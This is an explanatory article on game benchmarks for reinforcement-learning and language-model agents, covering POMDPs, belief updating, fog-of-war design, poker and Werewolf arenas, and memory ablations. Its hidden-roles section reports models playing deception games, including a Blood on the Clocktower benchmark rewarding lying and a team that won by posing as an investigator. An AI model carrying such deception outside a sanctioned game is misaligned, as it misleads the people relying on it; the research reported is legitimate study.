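# Game Environments as Benchmarks for Language-Model and Reinforcement-Learning Agents: Hidden Information, Pixels, Text and Structured Data

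## Agents, games and what the agent is allowed to see

A game benchmark is a standard test that scores an AI agent on how well it plays a game. An agent here is any program that chooses one action after another to reach a goal. It may be a neural network that learned the game by trial and error, or a language model of the kind behind chatbots. Researchers have used games this way since the early chess and checkers programs, partly for practical reasons. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, point out that games have a clear measure of success, run the same way in every laboratory, and are designed to challenge people, without favouring any algorithm.

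Most of these games hide something from the player, such as an opponent's cards or the far side of a map. An agent that sees everything can choose its move from the current position alone. When part of the game is hidden, the agent's score may also depend on how well it remembers, explores and guesses.

### A game with two lanes

A very small game can show the parts. Two lanes, left and right, lead to a base. One attacker waits in either lane with equal probability, and fog covers both. The agent commands a single defender. On each turn it can listen, guard the left lane or guard the right lane. If it listens, it receives a report of noise on the left or right, and each report is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If it guards a lane, the attacker charges and the game ends. The agent scores 1 if the defender is in the attacker's lane and 0 otherwise. The agent can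 listen at most three times before it must guard.

Suppose the attacker is on the left. The attacker's position and the turn number make up the state, which is everything that is true in the game at that moment. The agent receives only an observation, which at the start consists of the turn number and two fogged lanes. The agent then listens, and the game moves to a new state (attacker still on the left, turn two) and returns a new observation, "noise on the left". The score stays at 0 until the agent guards a lane. That action ends the game, and the program running it compares the defender's lane with the attacker's.

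Benchmarks for current models run the same loop with richer material. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on browser games. The model receives a screenshot and produces an action, the software carries it out, and a checker compares the resulting state with the goal. The checker reads the game's internal variables, which the model never sees. The benchmark depends on keeping this full view, used for scoring, separate from the partial view the model uses to play.

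### The same game in symbols

The standard model for an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by six components.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-lane game |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the possible states | attacker left or right, plus the turn number |
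| $A$ | the possible actions | listen, guard left, guard right |
| $T(s,a,s')$ | transition rule: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ | listening advances the turn; the attacker stays in its lane |
| $R(s,a)$ | reward for action $a$ in state $s$ | 1 for guarding the attacker's lane, otherwise 0 |
| $\Omega$ | the possible observations | noise left, noise right |
| $O(s',a,o)$ | observation rule: the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$ | after listening, 0.8 for the correct lane and 0.2 for the other |

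"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Without the last two rows, and with the agent seeing $s$ directly, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process, which describes games with no hidden information.

A benchmark designer hides information through the observation rule. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two ways this rule can leave an agent uncertain. A sensor can be noisy, like the reports in the two-lane game, or several states can produce the same observation because the agent senses only part of its surroundings. Fog of war, the rule in many strategy games that hides the parts of the map outside the sight of a player's own units, creates the second kind of uncertainty. If every report in the two-lane game read "noise on the left" wherever the attacker stood, the agent would learn nothing however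 long it listened.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) distinguishes the environment (states, actions and transitions) from the task, which includes the reward and the starting conditions. One environment can have many tasks. If the two-lane game deducted a tenth of a point for every report, the lanes and the fog would not change, but the agent would also have to decide when it had enough reports.

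### Updating a belief

The agent cannot see the state, but it can keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state the game might be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the old belief $b$ becomes a new belief $b'$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action but before the report. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely the report is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to one.

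Before any report, the agent assigns each lane a probability of 0.5. It then hears noise on the left. The attacker does not move, so the prediction stays at 0.5 for each lane. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the left lane and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the right. Dividing the left numerator by their sum gives a new belief in "left" of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. A second report of noise on the left raises it to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. If the third report is of noise on the right, the belief drops back to 0.8.

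At that point, an agent that acts only on the latest report guards the right lane and loses four times in five, while an agent that has kept its belief guards the left. An agent that ignores the reports wins 50% of games, one that follows only the latest report wins 80%, and one that follows the majority of three reports wins 89.6%, the best any agent can do in the fog. Without the fog, a competent agent wins every game.

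The sum in the formula gives older reports less weight when the attacker can move unseen. If the attacker changes lanes with probability 0.1 after each turn, a belief of 0.8 in "left" falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 before the next report arrives. If that report points right, the belief in "left" falls to about 0.42. If the attacker could not move, one report each way would cancel out and leave the belief at exactly 0.5.

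Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's past that could help it choose, so it can replace the full record of observations and actions. Their best-known example, the tiger problem, is close to the two-lane game, except that the agent loses points for gathering information. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and is correct 85% of the time. Opening a door blindly scores −45 on average, so a sensible agent listens first. With no limit on the number of turns, the best policy is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the accuracy of listening to 65%, the required lead grew from two reports to five. A designer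 who makes observations noisier therefore requires the agent to remember more as well as listen longer.

### Two kinds of contestant

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward, often in the same game that later tests it. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the usual procedure with Atari games. In each trial, the agent trained on one game for 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, or as much as 17 days of play. It then played 500 more episodes with learning switched off, and its score came from these. The researchers tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others, but they trained a new agent from scratch for each game, so only the learning method carried over.

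Developers train language models differently. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes how they first train a model to reproduce large collections of text, much of it from the web, and then refine it with human examples or rewards. Testers usually give the model no practice in a game before testing it there. The model reads the rules in its prompt, receives an observation, and writes an action for the surrounding software to execute. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats this set-up, too, as a POMDP, in which the agent chooses its next action from the history of observations, actions and rewards, and most actions are text. The model does not have to calculate a belief, though it may do something equivalent.

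If a reinforcement-learning agent and a language model each win the two-lane game 90% of the time, their scores reflect different things. The reinforcement-learning agent began with no notion of a lane or an attacker, so its score shows that its training method can find a good policy for this game, given enough rounds. The language model needed no practice rounds, but it may well have read about the tiger problem in a textbook, so its score reflects reading plus whatever it worked out during play. A single leaderboard that mixes the two kinds of score is hard to interpret. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning inside interactive environments, which is the subject of the survey by Zhang and colleagues. A benchmark report therefore has to state what practice each agent had, because the label "language model" no longer shows whether it had any.

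### From Atari to language models

The Arcade Learning Environment gave agents the 160 by 210 pixel screen of an Atari 2600 console and the 18 actions of its joystick. The reward was the change in the game's score. Little was hidden, although a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits Deep Q-Networks (DQN), published in 2015, as the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of these games.

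Hidden information is central to StarCraft II, a strategy game of economies and armies. Players see little beyond the area around their own units and must scout to find out what the opponent is building. The learning agents Vinyals and colleagues tested in 2017 played small practice scenarios about as well as a novice but made no significant progress in the full game. Two years later, AlphaStar was competing in it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaStar as a specialist system, distinct from agents meant to carry their skills between games. The NetHack Learning Environment, released in 2020, lets agents play a 1980s dungeon game whose map is drawn in text characters. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent cannot memorize the layout.

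From 2023 on, benchmark builders turned to language models, at first mostly presenting games as text. Clembench, AvalonBench and SmartPlay all date from that year, and AvalonBench uses a board game in which players conceal their roles. Builders soon added images. According to Ouyang and colleagues, BALROG offers classic games, including NetHack, in a language version and a visual one, VideoGameBench covers 23 video games, and Orak converts the state of 12 games into text before the model sees it. Their own GameWorld has 170 tasks in 34 browser games. TowerMind, a tower-defence game from 2026, can be presented as pixels, text or structured data, and ARC-AGI-3 tests current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on unfamiliar games with no written instructions.

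### What a score is evidence of

Game benchmarks are meant to measure a wider ability than skill at the game itself. Very often that ability is planning, which means choosing goals, resources and the order of steps over a long stretch of play. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, a quantity that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

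In Atari games, a higher score does not always mean a more capable agent. In tests by Bellemare and colleagues, the best policy in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape was to do nothing. An inactive agent lost no points, while the agents that played lost more points than they won, so a ranking by score would have placed the inactive agent above every agent that was trying to learn the game.

A test can just as easily fail an agent that has the ability being tested. A language model may correctly identify where the attacker is and still lose because it wrote "defend the left side" where the software expected GUARD_LEFT. Bean and colleagues found that about a fifth of benchmarks demand a particular output format, and they recommend testing the ability to follow it separately. Comparing scores across tests can also help show what a benchmark measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large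 language model evaluations* (2026) takes up two criteria from 1950s psychology: scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. If a planning score correlates more strongly with the ability to read small print on screenshots than with other planning scores, it is probably mislabeled.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that measurements $M(F)$ on a set of models $F$ support a conclusion $I$ only together with further assumptions $A$, which they write as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$. They propose stating the conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the conclusion to what that evidence supports. They work with prediction tasks such as image classification, but the scheme also applies fairly easily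 to games. To conclude that a model plans well because it won 90% of its games, one has to assume, among other things, that the hidden state did not leak, that the model was not replaying a known solution, and that no simpler strategy does equally well.

It is hard to establish from behaviour alone that an agent plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that excelled at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent improved when it had more time to compute, as a planner would. They did not accept this as proof, since a large stock of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence what it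 does. To check, they trained simple classifiers to read the agent's intended moves from its network's internal activity and watched these plans form and change. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. This showed that the agent was planning, but it required access to the network's internals, which most people who benchmark commercial models don't have. They have to argue from behaviour, which means building games in which strategies that don't involve planning lose.

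By that standard, the two-lane game is useless as a test of planning, because an agent can reach the maximum win rate of 89.6% by listening three times and going with the majority, which requires no foresight beyond counting. The game is a fair test of a more modest ability, using reports the agent can no longer see. An agent that acts only on its latest report cannot average more than 80%, so a win rate reliably above that, with no leak, shows that the agent is also using earlier reports.

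## Deciding what to hide from the agent

The two-lane game hides one fact, the attacker's lane, and an agent can handle this by remembering a few reports. A game designer's choice of what to hide determines which ability an agent needs and which shortcuts an agent without that ability can use.

### What a game can hide

The most familiar thing to hide is part of the map, as StarCraft II does with its fog. A player has to scout and then remember what the scout saw, because enemy units vanish from the screen when the scout dies or moves on. An agent can skip both steps if the opponent is predictable. For example, if the computer opponent always attacks along the same road in the sixth minute, an agent can win without scouting by always having its army on that road by then. A reinforcement-learning agent will probably discover this over thousands of practice games.

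In other games the agent sees only a small area around itself, which moves as it moves. It often has to explore systematically and piece together a map from these partial views. But if all the walls of a maze are connected, an agent can reach the exit without a map or memory by always following the wall on the same side.

Sometimes another player holds the missing information, such as a card in poker or a role in Werewolf. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargaining game where the hidden information is how much the other side values the books, hats and basketballs being bargained over. Luo and colleagues treat this kind of hidden information as a separate class because the agent has to infer what the other player knows or wants from that player's actions. Game theory offers a shortcut for two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.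 These games have an equilibrium strategy that no opponent can beat on average if the two swap seats. An agent that has learned something close to this strategy can do well at poker while ignoring its opponent's habits.

An opponent's simultaneous move differs from other hidden information because it does not exist until the agent has committed to its own move. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The agent cannot scout, so it has to predict the opponent's allocation from earlier rounds or play in a way that does not depend on prediction. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random breaks even on average against any opponent, and randomizing over good allocations offers similar protection in Blotto. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which reports on a competition that drew 944 language-model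 agents and other programs from 76 teams, describes a network of only 6.8 million parameters that won 78.4% of its Blotto games. The win rate alone does not show whether the network had learned to predict its opponents or only which allocations tend to win.

Finally, a game can hide its rules or its goal, as ARC-AGI-3 does, so that the agent has to experiment. An agent doesn't need to experiment if it saw a similar game in training, or if there are so few actions that it can succeed by trying everything.

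### When a look is worth its price

Whether an agent should scout under fog depends on the probabilities and on how many points the agent loses by scouting. In a variant of the two-lane game, a scout that always finds the attacker replaces the noisy reports, and using it subtracts 0.1 points. The agent knows from the rules that the attacker is on the left with probability 70%. An agent that guards the left lane without scouting scores 0.70 on average, while one that scouts first always picks the correct lane and scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.90.

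If the probability rises to 95%, guarding the left lane at once scores 0.95 on average, while scouting still scores 0.90, so the agent does better without scouting. In general, if the more likely lane has probability $p$ and scouting lowers the score by $c$, scouting is better only when $1 - c > p$. When $c$ is 0.1, $p$ must be below 0.9.

| Agent | Games at 70% | Games at 95% | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
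| Never scouts | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Always scouts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Scouts only when it pays | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 |

Fog therefore tests scouting only in games where the agent does better by scouting. A benchmark consisting entirely of 95% games would have just as much fog but would reward an agent that never scouts, while one consisting entirely of 70% games would give full marks to an agent that always scouts. A mixture would distinguish both from an agent that scouts only when it helps, but the last two rows differ by just 0.025, which would take many games to detect, so it is easier to log when each agent scouts.

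Scouting is worth less when it is noisy. If a report is correct 80% of the time and the agent is initially 70% sure of the left lane, one report raises its chance of picking the correct lane from 0.70 to 0.80, so the agent breaks even when scouting carries a penalty of 0.1. If the agent is initially 95% sure, a report of noise on the right lowers its belief in "left" only to about 0.83. The agent then guards the left lane whatever it hears, so the report is worthless even without a penalty, because scouting has value only when something the agent might observe would change what it does.

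### Settings for fog

The effect of a sight range depends on how fast units move. If an attacker advances one cell a turn and the defender needs three turns to reach its post, a sight range of three cells gives enough warning, and the agent never has to scout. With a range of two cells, the warning comes one turn too late. A designer who sets the range without checking it against movement speeds can easily end up with fog that hides nothing important.

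The next decision is whether the observation should include things the agent saw earlier but can no longer see. StarCraft II keeps explored terrain on the map but removes enemy units that have gone out of sight, so the player has to remember them. A benchmark meant to test memory should leave old sightings out. Including them makes sense when the benchmark is meant to test planning, since otherwise an agent that plans well may lose because it forgot where a bridge was.

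Fog can also stay in place, or it can move, as it does in TowerMind. If the same places stay dark in every game, an agent with enough practice learns what is usually there. Moving fog uncovers some places without any effort from the agent, so waiting may become a substitute for scouting. It also covers places the agent has already seen, and how long those sightings stay useful depends on what moves underneath. If the attacker in the two-lane game switches lanes with probability 0.1 each turn, a sighting that was certain at first is 90% reliable after one turn, 66% after five and 55% after ten. An agent that scouts once at the start and relies on that sighting all game would do badly here, but it would do well if the attacker never switched lanes.

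Scouting can use up points or energy, or occupy a unit that would otherwise be working. The drawback can also be less obvious, as in Dark Hex, one of the games Plomecka and colleagues use. Each player tries to connect two sides of a board without seeing the other's stones, and discovers a stone only by trying to place one on the same cell. In their version, a collision does not end the turn. But if the cell is empty, the player's stone stays there and the turn ends, so probing risks wasting the turn unless the player would have been content to move there anyway.

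### A five-by-five window

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) presents a grid game that combines several kinds of hidden information. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. It sees the 5 by 5 cells centred on itself as text, with up to a fifth of the symbols corrupted. It can use energy to scan, which widens the window for one step, or to measure, which reveals nearby cells whose contents are still undetermined. The board also contains "rule tiles", which change when the agent interacts with them. If the agent's energy is high, a rule tile becomes a key half the time. If the agent's energy is low and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes another hazard. The prompt lists the possible outcomes but not the conditions.

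By default, the generator places only two key fragments on the board. The agent has to get the third from a rule tile or an undetermined cell, which forces it to experiment but not to understand the rule. An agent that tries every rule tile early, while it still has plenty of energy, meets the favourable condition by accident.

The game's illustration shows a 9 by 9 board, but the results come from boards of 6 by 6, 8 by 8 and 10 by 10. Five models from 2025 played 50 random games at each size, with every disturbance switched on. The environment changed every 25 steps, the agent was teleported every 50, and its movement and sensing became less reliable at step 100.

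| Model | Wins, 6×6 | Wins, 8×8 | Wins, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Excluding Qwen3, which won one game in 150, the models together won 45% of games on the smallest board, 33% on the middle one and 31.5% on the largest. Most of the drop comes between the smallest and middle boards, where the window starts to hide cells even from an agent near the middle. The outer ring of cells is always wall, so on a 6 by 6 board an agent near the middle can see every cell it could walk on. On a 10 by 10 board it sees at most 25 of the 64 cells inside the wall.

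The losses can't be attributed to the hidden cells alone, because a bigger board also means longer walks, and longer games run into more disturbances. GPT-5.2 needed 35 steps on average to win on the smallest board and 85 on the largest, which is long enough to include a teleport. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka kept the window at 5 by 5 throughout, so isolating its effect would require keeping the board at 10 by 10 and varying the window from 3 by 3 up to the whole board.

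The paper attributes the changing order of the models to different strategies suiting different conditions. This may be right, but with 50 games the margin of error on each win rate is about ±14 percentage points, so chance could explain most of the changes in order. The separate tests of single disturbances used only five games per setting. A model with a true win rate of 50% will win at least four of five games nearly 20% of the time, so confirming that moderate noise helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro would take far more games.

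The record of actions is more informative about scouting than the win rates are. Apart from Qwen3, the models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini looked around the most at the start and needed the fewest steps in the games it won, which fits the idea that early scouting saves walking later, but it did not win more often. Qwen3 hardly looked around at all and spent its energy interacting with tiles. The prompt gave the models some help with remembering by including their recent actions and a log of notable events, each with a 3 by 3 view of the surroundings.

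### Hidden cards

The largest current tests of how language models handle hidden information held by an opponent are on Game Arena, a platform where Google DeepMind and Kaggle have models play one another. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents the platform's poker game as a test of quantifying uncertainty, in which models have to infer an opponent's hand and adapt to the opponent's style.

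*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which two models play runs of 100 hands of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, where each player has two private cards. Each model sees the full history of the run and, after every hand, both players' cards, even if one player folded. Folded cards would stay secret in ordinary poker, so a model here gets more evidence about its opponent in fewer hands. To cancel out luck, the models play the same 100 deals twice, swapping seats and cards the second time.

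The prompt also instructs models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. The organisers had good reason to state an objective, because a model without one might play cautiously to protect its money. But the instruction steers every model towards the one approach that doesn't require reading opponents. A high score can come from sound default play, adaptation or both. Comparing the first and last 20 hands of a run could separate the two, since only a model that adapts should improve against the same opponent.

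In the February 2026 round, ten models played about 180,000 hands each. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. GPT-5.2 voluntarily put money into 96% of its hands and GPT-5 mini into 90%, so willingness to bet does not explain the gap. Grok 4 finished third although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It beat GPT-5 mini in 90% of their matches, and large wins like these kept its average high. The ranking therefore partly reflects how much a model wins from the weakest player.

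Plomecka and colleagues give newer standings for 28 models, based on games played up to 8 October 2026. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, with the weakest model set to 0.

| Model | Poker rating (95% interval) | Place in poker, of 28 | Place in chess, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 439 (418 to 458) | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 (403 to 433) | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 412 (396 to 431) | 3 | 9 |
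| Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 (367 to 392) | 4 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 377 (362 to 391) | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 187 (157 to 213) | 27 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 (−76 to 66) | 28 | 6 |

The top three are close. GPT-6 Astra's 22-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol means it would win about 53% of their matches. Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads the combined ranking over all ten games, was not yet in the poker table.

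The last two columns are evidence that poker measures something chess does not. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks sixth in chess, where both players see everything, and last in poker, where they don't. The cause may be poor reasoning about hidden cards, or something simpler, such as trouble with the answer format. In the harness that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe, a model that gives two illegal answers in a row automatically checks or folds, so repeated formatting errors would look like timid play in the results. Before drawing a conclusion about how models reason about hidden cards, one would want to see how often each model's answers were rejected.

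### Hidden roles

In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, eight models talk and vote. Two are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a player each night, and the other six try to vote them out by day. One of the six, the Seer, can learn other players' identities. The software tags every event with the players allowed to see it and sends each model only the events it is allowed to see. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranked highest across about 31,500 games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also rated each model by role, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning hurt their side when they played the Seer. They suspect these models struggled to share what they knew without drawing suspicion.

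Rating by role matters because a werewolf knows which side every player is on and a plain villager doesn't, so a single win rate combines results from roles that require very different amounts of inference. The competition in *MINDGAMES* included a similar game, Secret Mafia, in which one team raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while as mafia it was already winning around nine games in ten. Several teams also reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright when playing as mafia, which they attributed to training that rewards truthfulness. A low score in such a role may therefore reflect unwillingness to deceive rather than an inability to reason about other players.

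Villagers can also do better without getting better at reading people. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) analyses *The Traitors*, a television game much like Werewolf. If the uninformed players vote at random, the traitors can coordinate their votes and hide among the random ones. If everyone agrees to vote for the person on their left, anyone who votes differently stands out. A team of agents that adopts this convention gains an advantage. Opponents' mistakes can help too. In the final stage of Secret Mafia, 50.3% of games contained at least one invalid action, and the organisers concluded that its rankings partly rewarded agents for surviving other agents' errors.

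Werewolf is not among the ten games in the November 2026 ranking. A more recent test of hidden roles, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), had models play 386 games of *Blood on the Clocktower*, which is similar to Werewolf but has more elaborate roles. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which means it would win roughly 92% of games between them. In one game, the lead player on its team posed as an investigator and denounced a teammate who had volunteered to be sacrificed. When another player confirmed that the teammate had been evil, the lead player became the most trusted player and won. This strategy probably required some grasp of what the other players believed. However, each side consisted of copies of one model, so part of the advantage may come from having teammates that reason similarly.

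Practice makes all of these scores harder to interpret. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three social games and tested it against the much larger Gemma-3-27B. Its win rate rose from 33% to 81% on those games, and from 39% to 54% on three other social games it had not practised. The gain was 15 points on the unpractised games, compared with 48 on the practised ones, so only some of what it learned carried over.

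## Testing whether the hidden information changes the result

Adding fog to a game does not necessarily make it a test of memory or inference. For instance, if an opponent always attacks along the same road, the agent does not need to scout. Four checks can help detect this problem: playing with the fog off, removing the agent's memory, testing an agent that sees only the clock, and asking the agent about what it cannot see.

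### Playing with the fog off

The obvious first test is to have the same agent play the same maps with and without fog of war. RTSGameBench, a set of strategy-game tests, runs each mini-game either with fog or without it, never both, so readers can't tell from its scores how fog affected the results.

If the language model wins equally often with and without fog, the hidden information may be irrelevant to winning, or the model may be unable to use it even when it is visible. A simple scripted player that reads the full map can help distinguish these cases. If the script wins more often without fog and the language model doesn't, the information is useful but the model is failing to use it.

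A lower win rate shows the effect of hiding information only if nothing else changed. This is hard to ensure with language models because hiding something often means rewriting the prompt. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) had 12 models play 119 Chinese chess endgames against a strong chess program. The model's side could force checkmate in every endgame. In one version, the model received the updated board and a list of legal moves after every turn, and could try out moves on a copy of the board. In the restricted version, it saw the board once and then had to work out the position from the moves played. The average win rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%, which looks like evidence that the models lost track of the board.

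However, the restricted version also had a different system prompt, so Chai and colleagues retested the two strongest models with the prompt held fixed, on positions these models had already solved with the board in view.

| Condition | GPT-5.5 wins | Gemini 3.1 Pro wins |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, with board updates and extra commands | 39.7% | 48.3% |
| Fixed prompt, with neither | 38.1% | 41.7% |
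| Original restricted version | 9.5% | 20.0% |

Removing the board updates and commands lowered GPT-5.5's win rate by 1.6 points and Gemini's by 6.6. Their win rates in the original restricted version were another 28.6 and 21.7 points lower. So for these two models, most of the apparent effect of hiding the board came from something else in the set-up. The other ten models may have depended more on the board, but the rerun did not include them.

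Fog that disables units causes a similar problem. In a hypothetical tower-defence game, towers stop firing when fog covers them, and an agent wins 80% of its games in clear weather and 50% in fog. To find out why, the designer can add a third version in which the same towers stop firing but the whole map stays visible. If the agent wins 55% of those games, 25 of the 30 percentage points lost come from having fewer working towers, and at most 5 come from not seeing the map. Without the third version, readers would probably attribute the whole drop to a failure to cope with hidden information. The same caution applies to TowerMind's moving fog.

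### Taking away the memory

Even if fog changes the result, memory may not help, because an agent may have no way to work out the hidden facts from what it has seen. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that receive more information about the state with agents that receive less, keeping other factors such as the learning algorithm and network size roughly equal. It calls a game memory-improvable if the better-informed agents perform better, which leaves a gap that an agent with memory can try to close.

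Take some invented numbers. An agent without memory scores 0.70 with a full view and 0.40 in fog. The same agent with memory scores 0.60 in fog. The fog costs the memoryless agent 0.30, and memory brings back 0.20 of that:

$$\frac{0.60-0.40}{0.70-0.40}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The full view is often an unfair upper bound, though. Tao and colleagues show this with Battleship, in which a player fires at a grid to sink ships it cannot see. In the poorest of their three views, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit, so it has to remember where it has already fired. The middle view is a grid of all its past hits and misses, and the richest view also shows the ships. An agent with an excellent memory can match the middle view but not the richest one, because it never saw the ships.

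In the two-lane game, the share recovered also depends on the choice of ceiling. An agent that follows only the latest report scores 80%, which is the floor, and the best possible agent in the fog scores 89.6%. If the ceiling is an agent that sees the attacker and scores 100%, the best agent in the fog recovers only 48% of the loss. If the ceiling is instead an agent with all three reports on its screen, it recovers 100%. Papers should state the ceiling next to any "share recovered", and for a test of memory the better ceiling is a view that lists everything the agent has already seen.

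Tao and colleagues used this method to assemble POBAX, a suite of games and control tasks. It includes Battleship, several mazes, and a survival game in which they cropped the player's inventory out of the picture. For each task they set a floor, an agent that acts on the current observation alone, and a ceiling. The ceiling was a calculated optimal player in Battleship and an agent that could see its inventory in the survival game. They then trained three kinds of memory agent, repeating the experiments with 30 random seeds. All three kinds beat the floor and fell short of the ceiling. They left one maze out of the suite because it was too hard for all three to explore. Memory may matter a great deal in that maze, but this method can't show it until some agent learns to play.

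The same paper contains a warning about the method. In some simulated walking tasks, Tao and colleagues hid part of the robot's state, such as its joint speeds. Agents with memory and this partial view often did better than memoryless agents with the full view. Memory can't supply more information than the full state contains, so the networks with memory must have had some other advantage, and may have been easier to train on these tasks.

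To catch this, one has to test the memory agent with the full view as well. Suppose the agent from the invented example turns out to score either 0.70 or 0.90 there:

| | Without memory | With memory, case A | With memory, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Fog | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In case A, the two agents score the same when everything is visible, and the fog lowers the score by 0.30 without memory and by 0.10 with it. Memory therefore does make up for two thirds of the loss. In case B, the memory agent scores 0.20 higher even when nothing is hidden, and the fog lowers both agents' scores by 0.30. Memory has made up for none of the loss, although the two fog scores are the same as in case A.

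Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, give names to the two differences. The "memory bias" is what memory adds or subtracts with a full view:

$$\text{Bias}=J(\text{memory, full view})-J(\text{no memory, full view})$$

The "observability gap" is what the memory agent loses when the view becomes partial:

$$\text{Gap}=J(\text{memory, full view})-J(\text{memory, partial view})$$

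Here $J$ is the average score. In case B the bias is 0.20 and the gap is 0.30.

To measure both, Wang and colleagues built ten games that each come in a full and a partial version, with the same image format and five actions, so that the same network can play either. They compared seven memory designs. Two of these had almost identical scores in the partial versions, 0.469 and 0.471, but one had a gap 0.090 smaller than the other's and a bias 0.091 more negative, so it was better at making up for hidden information but worse at everything else. All seven designs had a negative bias on average, meaning they did worse than a memoryless network when nothing was hidden. Comparing the agents only on the partial versions would therefore tend to understate how much memory helped them make up for hidden information.

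Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested whether memory helps in 37 scenarios where several reinforcement-learning agents work as a team. They trained agents with and without memory ten times each, paired the runs by random seed, and compared the results within each pair. Agents with memory did reliably better in 16 scenarios, or 43%. That figure is slightly low because it includes five scenarios from the original version of Overcooked, a cooking game that hides nothing. Without those five, the result is 16 of 32.

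In all 37 scenarios, the agents' actions depended statistically on what they had seen earlier, even where memory did not raise the score. An agent's use of past observations therefore doesn't show that the game requires memory.

A negative result can also reflect a limitation of the learning algorithm rather than the game. One of the scenarios that failed was Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other clues. Human players rely heavily on remembering clues, but Tessera and colleagues suggest that the two training algorithms they used did not learn to use memory in this game.

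### An agent that sees only the clock

Sometimes an agent doesn't need to observe or remember anything because every game goes much the same way. The best-known case is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 small battles in StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is within that unit's range, so SMAC became a popular test of teamwork with limited information. By 2022 the best methods were winning nearly every battle on most maps.

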